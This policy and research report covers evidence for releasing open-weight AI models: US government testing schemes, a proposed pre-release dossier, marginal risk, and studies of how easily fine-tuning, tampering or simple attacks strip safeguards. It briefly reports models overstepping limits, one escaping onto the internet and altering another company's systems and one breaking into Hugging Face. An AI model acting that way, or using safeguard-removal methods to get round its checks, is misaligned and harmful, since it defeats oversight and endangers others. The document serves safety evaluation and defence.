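Federal policy is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators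 of critical infrastructure.

In some ways this is better evidence than any of the state laws provide, because officials test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's summary, and they test it before anyone else outside the company has it. But participation is voluntary, and the order covers only hacking, so a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify it for testing. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that officials completed the framework by its August deadline and had begun talks on the next steps.

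The scheme apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, infers this from the few public details and attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. He gives Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During testing, version 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would need less review than version 1.1 if open-weight models are excluded.

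Defenders of the exclusion argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from hosted models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but a hosted model's developer can at least intervene. A better answer is that the order's tests measure how well a model can hack, and that ability remains when the safeguards are gone. If anything, the results matter more for a model whose safeguards will not last.

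MacCarthy also considers the scheme voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. That threat is credible, since the government restricted two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order. But the threat is a poor substitute for a rule, because developers cannot know in advance what evidence would satisfy officials.

### The White House accord

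On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and stop the models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to hire an independent auditor to check those controls and to set up a board committee to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

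Trump called AI developers' voluntary safety commitments "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety but did not name any members. Neither article mentions a requirement for companies to send the government evidence or finish an audit before releasing a model.

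An auditor who reports to the board can still help if the board listens. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before one of the models broke into Hugging Face. An independent auditor's findings might have been harder to dismiss than employees' concerns, but the same directors and executives would have decided how to respond.

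The accord covers some open-weight developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. The Chinese companies behind Qwen, Kimi and GLM did not sign, so the accord does not cover many of the open-weight models that people now download and modify most.

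## What should the dossier for an irreversible release contain?

None of the laws in the previous section specifies what evidence would justify publishing weights that nobody can recall. Researchers have been trying to answer this question since 2025, and four of their proposals are detailed enough to build a dossier from.

### Four proposals

Tse and colleagues, whose November 2026 framework is the most detailed, would have a developer judge a release on four dimensions:

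- Deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what rules. For open weights, that could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer in any country.
- Threat source is who or what might cause harm. Possible attackers range from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to teams with as much money, data and skill as a developer.
- Enabling capability is the most dangerous work a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after modifying it.
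- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

Environment, threats and capability determine how much risk the release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
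|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious modification | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Releases the model in stages or to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and re-evaluates the model |

Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open weights because a developer keeps more control over a hosted model. They don't say how much lower the thresholds should be, and they leave the choice of zone to an overall judgement, so two developers could easily place the same model in different zones. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and benefits from this discretion. Resilience is also hard for a developer to judge, because people will download the weights in countries with much weaker defences than its own.

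Özcan and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that developers should open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety, and should not release it at all if they cannot do so safely. They recommend a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a system to the evidence for each. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds with outside specialists, because developers currently reach very different conclusions. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common test existed to settle the question.

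Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers mostly use evaluations designed for closed models, which miss the risks specific to open weights. They proposed more suitable approaches and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four of these approaches. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A dossier based on these approaches would therefore require most developers to do work they don't do now.

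*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, addresses the narrower question of whom testers should imagine as the attacker. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before testing. He deliberately leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

All four proposals start from the fact that a developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, and all conclude that the usual tests are not enough. They differ on what to do with a dangerous model that is no worse than models people can already download. Tse and colleagues would treat the added risk as minimal. Özcan and colleagues, read strictly, would still have the developer withhold the model, because the existence of other dangerous models doesn't make this one safe.

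### What the dossier should contain

The proposals imply eight items. As in a safety case, each supports a claim that evidence could contradict.

| Item | Claim it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and planned release | The developer tested the same model that people will download. | The weights, tools or release plan changed after testing. |
| Worst-case capability | The attacker described in the dossier could not cause a specified serious harm with the model, even after modifying it. | A tester with the same resources gets clearly more dangerous results. |
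| Safeguard durability | Removing the safeguards would cost at least a stated amount. | Someone removes them for less. |
| Expected spread | The developer knows roughly who will be able to run the model. | A compressed version works nearly as well on much cheaper hardware. |
| Comparison with available models | The release adds little to what attackers can already do. | The models in the comparison are harder to get or easier to control. |
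| State of defences | Defenders can handle the misuse that the model makes possible. | Defenders need more time than the release plan allows. |
| Plan for failure | Someone can still limit the damage if the developer is wrong. | The plan depends on recalling copies, or on people who have not agreed to help. |
| Independent review | The conclusions do not depend on the developer's word. | The reviewer could not modify the weights, or had a stake in the result. |

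The dossier should identify the exact model, because developers often adjust a model until shortly before release. They could include a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Tse and colleagues would also have developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A company that tested a model for hosting and then decides to publish it would therefore need new tests.

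The section on worst-case capability has to name a specific harm. Özcan and colleagues describe two 2025 reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, while the research organisation RAND looked at general-purpose language models and was much more worried. They agreed that AI could not yet create a biological threat without human expertise. A developer that promised only to assess "biological risk" could have cited whichever report suited it.

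The section also has to describe the attacker. Zhang does this with six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. He looked for descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies. The company Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and at least three described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing on the subject.

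These details can change the result of a test. Suppose a model completes one step of an attack in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A developer that chooses the number of attempts after seeing the results can make the same model look safe or dangerous. Zhang therefore compares his proposal to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial.

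Even a thorough search for dangerous abilities can miss some. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The dossier should therefore state how hard the testers tried to find them, so a reviewer can judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

Safeguard durability matters only if the model would be too dangerous without its safeguards, because the whole case for release then depends on them. Otherwise, the developer can admit, without weakening its case, that the safeguards are easy to remove. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove would stop a lone professional with $10,000, one of the attackers in RAND's work on weight theft. It would not stop Magic's undergraduate, who could then post the stripped model for the professional to download. The relevant budget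 is therefore that of the best-funded person willing to share the stripped model.

To estimate how widely the model could spread, the developer can compress it and test what hardware can run the compressed version. *Background*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Takedown requests can reach data centres more easily than private computers, so the estimate also affects the plan for failure. That plan can name contacts at hosting sites and cybersecurity agencies, and describe how to recognise derivatives of the model.

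Defenders are a better source than the developer on the state of defences. A software company knows how long it needs to fix a flaw and get the fix to its customers. If the release is two months away and the fix will take five, the developer can see without estimating any probabilities that the fix will come three months too late.

An independent reviewer should check the other seven items by repeating the tests behind them. The reviewer needs the weights to do this, because someone with only an API cannot repeat the modifications that an attacker would make. The reviewer also needs to be free to report results that differ from those in the dossier.

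Eight items would be far too many for a small model that transcribes speech. Its developer could identify the model, explain why it has no dangerous capability and leave out the rest. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses the EU law principle that a regulator should not demand a burdensome test if a lighter one is equally effective. To apply it, regulators need researchers to report how burdensome their tests are as well as what they reveal. But small size alone is a poor reason to exempt a model. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* points out that people make synthetic child sexual abuse material with image models that have far fewer than 10 billion parameters, the threshold US policy used at the time.

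### Marginal risk

The comparison with available models is the most disputed item. It is meant to establish marginal risk, the risk the release adds beyond that of the models and tools people already have. For example, if people can learn lock-picking at least as well from a library book as from a model, withholding the model will prevent few burglaries.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this idea central to the debate on open weights. They compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For a model that might help criminals write fraudulent emails, the steps would be:

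1. Specify the threat, including who sends the emails, to whom and for what purpose.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Show how much more fraud the open model would make possible.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most did not establish the marginal risk. This explained some of the disagreement between researchers. One could show that a model gave dangerous information and another that the same information was online, and both could be right because they had done different steps of the risk assessment. But a lack of good studies is not evidence that the marginal risk is low. Kapoor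 and colleagues did judge it low in some cases, such as using AI to search for software flaws, where society had experience with earlier tools. That judgement was reasonable for the models of early 2024 but may not apply to much more capable ones.

NTIA adopted the concept in its report later that year. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
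- The risk is greater than the risk from non-AI technology and from less powerful AI models.
- The risk comes from future open-weight models and goes beyond the risk from those already released.

NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. Yet its third condition lets a developer leave out every risk that earlier open-weight models pose. The agency also acknowledged that evidence of a new model's risks might appear only after its release. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict those available at the time.

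Marginal risk has since become the usual standard. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that people should judge open models this way. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other downloadable models before publishing it. According to Zhang, models such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did about as well in OpenAI's tests of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk, though they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

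The result depends on what the developer counts as available. A hosted model may have the same abilities as an open-weight one, but attackers can use them only if they get past its safeguards. The difficulty of doing so varies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that two leading hosted models withstood its attacks, while its attacks on two others succeeded for under $300. Even the availability of the weaker two doesn't justify publishing an equally capable model, because their developers can still intervene.

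Developers should treat benefits the same way. NTIA applies its three conditions to benefits as well as risks. If a rival's open-weight model already gives attackers nearly everything a new model would, it probably gives hospitals and researchers nearly everything too. A developer that counts only the risks the new model adds, but all of its benefits, makes the release look better than it is.

### How far open models trail closed ones

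Open-weight models usually reach a given capability level some months after the best closed models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of this delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months.

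AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.AI, in two ways. The first test was a set of 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and website security, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted Anthropic model released four months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

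The estimate probably understates what open-weight models can do, because AISI did not try to get the most out of them. It also cannot be used to predict how soon they will match the unusually large improvement AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading US models at hacking.

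Estimates for general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. The gap varies between tasks, however. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test in which models looked for 717 known problems in research papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77% of them and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 52%. On the 47 most serious problems they were much closer, finding 45 and 42. A dossier therefore needs a comparison on tasks that resemble the harm in question, since a general index could hide a dangerous strength.

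The dossier should also compare costs, which scores don't show. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices. With the same budget, an attacker could try about 45 times as many targets with the DeepSeek model.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If defenders need six months and a comparable open-weight model arrives after four, attackers have two months to exploit whatever remains unfixed. The developer of the open-weight model could avoid this by waiting, provided no one else published a similar model first.

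The delay also exposes a weakness in the levels of testing that Tse and colleagues propose. They want the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for models that match it and lighter ones for models well below it. But the best open-weight models are usually behind the frontier, so few would get the most intensive evaluation, even when they are more dangerous than anything people can already download. A developer could also get lighter testing for the same model by waiting for closed models to improve.

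### The moving baseline

Suppose the risk from open-weight models is now 100 on some scale, and each new release raises it by 5%. After ten releases, the risk is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. Each developer could truthfully report that its model added only 5%, even though the total has risen by about 63%. A similar problem arose with medical devices when companies compared each new hip implant only with an earlier one.

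The calculation assumes that each release adds to the risk from earlier ones. The risks from ten equally capable models would not add up in this way, because an attacker needs only the best one. But developers keep improving their models, and no test can measure risk to within 5%, so each of the ten developers would probably report no measurable increase.

One solution is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, the situation on a particular date. If the limit were 25% above that baseline, the first four releases in the example would stay below it, reaching about 122. The fifth would reach 128 and need a different justification.

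A fixed baseline limits the total increase, which is what potential victims care about. It also stops two developers from each using the other's model to excuse its own. California's SB 53 partly prevents this too. Developers would also know the limit in advance, instead of guessing what rivals will publish before their own release.

The strongest objection is that if the fourth model is already on thousands of computers, blocking a fifth that is only slightly more dangerous prevents very little harm and loses nearly all of the fifth model's benefits. The rule also seems unfair, because the fifth developer added no larger a percentage than the first, and it would reward whoever published early. Foreign releases would use up the allowance too, so a country could block its own developers because of models it had no power to stop. The baseline also gets harder to apply over time, because nobody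 can run a trial in which people have only the tools of 2023, and defences have changed since then.

These objections are good reasons not to make a fixed baseline an automatic ban, but they don't justify letting the baseline rise with every release. A dossier could compare the model with today's downloadable models, to show what this release adds, and with a fixed baseline, to show how far the total has risen. Crossing the limit set for the fixed comparison would trigger a wider review. Reviewers could then raise the baseline if they found that defences had caught up, for example because most software makers had fixed the flaws that recent models can exploit. Tse and colleagues make a similar proposal, asking developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase calls for a different threshold. But a developer has little reason to conclude that its own release goes too far,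 so someone else should make that judgement.

### An invented dossier

In this invented example, a company wants to publish the weights of Heron-90B, a general-purpose model that is good at programming. The main concern is that criminals could use it to break into company networks. Before testing, the company and its reviewer choose 100 hacking tasks and agree that the company may publish if the modified model completes at most five more of them than attackers can already complete with available models.

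| Item | What the company submits | Reviewer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and planned release | A hash of the weights, with unrestricted download from 1 March | The hash matches the tested files. |
| Worst-case capability | 62 of 100 tasks, after fine-tuning by a team with the skills, money and time of a criminal group | Sound. The reviewer's own version completes 63. |
| Safeguard durability | Removal takes one day and costs $300 | Sound. The company does not rely on the safeguards. |
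| Expected spread | A compressed version completes 55 tasks on a $4,000 computer | Sound. Many criminals could afford this. |
| Comparison with available models | A leading rival model completes 65 tasks | Weak. The rival is a hosted model with strong safeguards. |
| State of defences | Software makers have fixed 70% of the flaws that Heron found and need four months for the rest | Sound. The software makers confirm it. |
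| Plan for failure | Named contacts at hosting sites and cybersecurity agencies, and a method for recognising derivatives | Useful for warnings, but it cannot recall copies. |
| Independent review | An outside laboratory had the weights for six weeks, for a fixed fee | Sound. |

In the company's comparison, Heron completes three fewer tasks than a model that attackers can already use, so the company would be allowed to publish Heron. The reviewer instead compares Heron with the best model that anyone can download, modified in the same way. That model completes 41 tasks and Heron completes 21 more, which exceeds the limit of five.

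The correction also makes another item, the unfixed flaws, a reason to delay Heron, because criminals who downloaded it in March could exploit them for months. The flaws were no reason for delay while attackers seemed to have an equally good tool already. The company decides to host the model until July and gives the software makers access first.

In June another developer publishes a model that completes 60 tasks after modification. Heron is now only two tasks ahead, so it passes the agreed rule even though it is no safer than before. However, the reviewer had also recorded 41 tasks as a fixed baseline and required a wider review of any model that exceeded it by more than 15. Heron is six tasks over that limit, so the wider review has to establish whether the software makers have finished their fixes and their customers have installed them.

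## How can worst-case capability and lasting safeguards be tested before release?

The fictional company behind Heron-90B tested its model after a skilled team had modified it. Real developers of open-weight models have usually tested only the version they were about to publish. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

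### Why testing the published version is not enough

Tests give a model no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on a set of long questions about biological threats, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI modified the model as an attacker would, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

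Dombrowski and colleagues measured this difference in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied the share of dangerous requests that a model complied with by its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to weapons. The largest Llama model got about 85% of the biology questions right. If a model with that accuracy complies with 5% of dangerous requests, its combined score is about 0.04, which rises to about 0.81 if someone removes the safeguards and it complies with 95%.

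With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 on biology whatever their size, because the larger ones could answer more questions correctly but also refused more reliably. Without safeguards, the score rose with size. A developer who tested only the published versions could therefore conclude that a very large model was no more dangerous than a small one. The pattern was the same in both model families tested, but two is a small sample, and the measure is rough because a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on WMDP's harmless ones.

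Even if nobody modifies the model, testers cannot try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (fragments of text) than particles in the known universe. The model may therefore be able to give a worse answer than any that testers find.

Che and colleagues suggest testing models under attacks that change the weights or internal signals, even when most users will only type prompts. They borrow the principle from engineers, who design buildings to withstand several times their expected load. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which they had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. AISI also ran its own prompt-based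 attack, which it kept secret from the researchers working on the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

Modifying a model gives a higher estimate of what it can do, but the estimate is still a lower bound, because a better-funded or cleverer attacker might get the model to do more. At best, testers can work as hard as the strongest attacker they consider realistic.

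### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is the best-documented attempt to test worst-case capability before a major open release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million of computing time. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss-120b much further.

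The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its performance on general tests stayed about the same. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, to try to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They let the biology version search the web and gave it specialist material. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

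OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the level that its safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be below High, so it used o3 as a reference point. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading the model's safeguards. It also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

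| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above the experts, below o3, and about level with the three open-weight models |
| Practical know-how that biologists rarely write down | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and the experts' median of 42%, slightly above DeepSeek |
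| Finding errors in protocols that are not online | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |
| Four tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below o3, with a gain from the extra training too small to distinguish from chance |
| Five simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

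The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the biology gain came from ending refusals, but the original model had never refused the hacking tasks. It failed those for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one breaking into a live system probably could not.

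The comparison with the open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with unmodified models that an attacker could have improved. If one of those models still performed as well, releasing gpt-oss probably added little risk.

### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a review of the method by SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. Some of these changed the tests. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding faults in protocols and a test whose answers the model could not have seen online.

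OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after modification. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. The outside experts improved the study, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

The models available for comparison also changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI had mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A release that might have stood out in June no longer did by August. Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger of relying on a changing baseline and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

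### What the study could not show

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Many of their results had margins of error of several percentage points. They also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the released weights.

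A more serious limit is that the results applied to one model at one time. The hacking version failed mostly because it was poor at long tasks in general, and developers have greatly improved that ability since. In AISI's simulated network attack, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a leading hosted model from late 2025. That network differed from OpenAI's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that open-weight models can now complete at least part of a simulated attack.

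The biology result is probably out of date too. OpenAI began treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, shortly before it published gpt-oss. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so a developer who repeated the study today could not count on its modified model staying below the threshold. If the model reached the threshold, the case for release would depend on safeguards that an attacker could not remove. Wallace and colleagues expected this, and wrote that continued safe releases would probably need methods that stop people from training a model for certain tasks.

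### How easily safeguards come off

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for building lasting safeguards into models. Many are forms of "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress specific knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

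The method that best balanced suppression and usefulness cut the score to 26% with little damage to the model's other abilities, but the most effective tampering attack brought it back up to 66%. For every method that left the model useful, attacks raised the score by more than 30 points within 16 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Models treated with TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) scored only 36% after attack, but they had become nearly useless, and their rating for written answers had fallen from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

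All these models came from Llama-3-8B, so the exact numbers may not hold for others. The result still shows why claims of durability also need a test of ordinary usefulness, since a developer could make any model safe by damaging it so badly that nobody would want to download it.

### How durability tests go wrong

TAR's creators had reported that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the public models and, at first, the creators' own code.

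In the original tests of TAR, two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only its random elements. The original results fell within the range they saw, so the creators had reported them accurately. But the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The creators stopped testing too early, since an attacker would keep trying.

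The question format also affected the results. An earlier version of TAR scored about 25%, no better than guessing, when testers used the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Qi and colleagues also restored much of the suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning on text that did not contain it, which would have been impossible if the knowledge had been erased.

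Averages can hide failures too. The TAR paper tests its method against 28 "adversaries" and reports the average result in its main table. For biology, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of attack on the same data with different settings. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and one restores it to 65%. The average is about 26%, which looks excellent, but every attacker who hears about the successful attack will use it.

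Qi and colleagues tested only the kinds of attack that the two defences were meant to stop, but research in 2026 has gone further. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all, since a model usually has the harmful knowledge already. When they used simpler, well-known attacks on models with defences against fine-tuning, success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same argument about people who run their own copies, because changing the prompts or the model's internal signals takes far fewer resources than training. A developer who tests only against fine-tuning may therefore miss easier attacks that get past the safeguards.

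Shared test suites should make it harder to choose only attacks that a model's safeguards are likely to withstand. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one framework and measures how harmful and how useful a model is after tampering. *TamperTest* tracks the model throughout an attack instead of only before and after, and condenses the result into one score for comparing models. However, developers can prepare for standard attacks.

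### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The alternative is to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents about sensitive biology. The strictest filter discarded 8% to 9% of documents. A more selective filter, in which a second program checked the documents that the first had flagged, added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

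The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests but knew much less about the sensitive topics. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted relearning this material, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

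But filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage there, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second defence, which disrupts how the model processes such text, helped against this. No combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They point out that someone who can find the passage could often read it without a model, so the help may be small. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for a capable model that can combine and explain many passages.

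It is also unclear how much needing 10,000 steps would deter an attacker. The online essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the attack cost about $200, which is plausible because O'Brien and colleagues report that it took 17 hours on two AI chips. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least 5,000 times that budget. The better argument for filtering is that suitable data is hard to get. WMDP and its related training texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. An attacker would need dangerous material and the expertise to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

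Their models were also small and deliberately not competitive with others of their size. According to the essay, there was no known rigorous study of how resistance to tampering changes with scale. A larger model takes more compute per fine-tuning step, but it might need fewer steps to learn the missing knowledge.

Results were less encouraging for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much larger model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from its training data and roughly halved the amount from several other biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter may matter a lot, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them. Filtering seems to work best on whole areas of technical knowledge, and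 it works poorly on tendencies such as producing abusive text, which don't depend on particular facts. It may not be practical for hacking, because defenders need the same knowledge.

A developer has to filter training data before the main training run but may find out only at the end that the filter failed, when starting again could cost as much as the first run. A regulator that first sees the evidence two weeks before release can reject a badly filtered model, but by then it is too late to ask for a better filter. Developers who plan to publish weights would need to test their filters on smaller models early on.

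### From test scores to real harm

All these studies rely on written or simulated tests, and a high score on one does not mean that a real person could do harm with the model. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly for biology in a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters around the models switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

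The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The people with AI got further on average and did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74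 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62 times.

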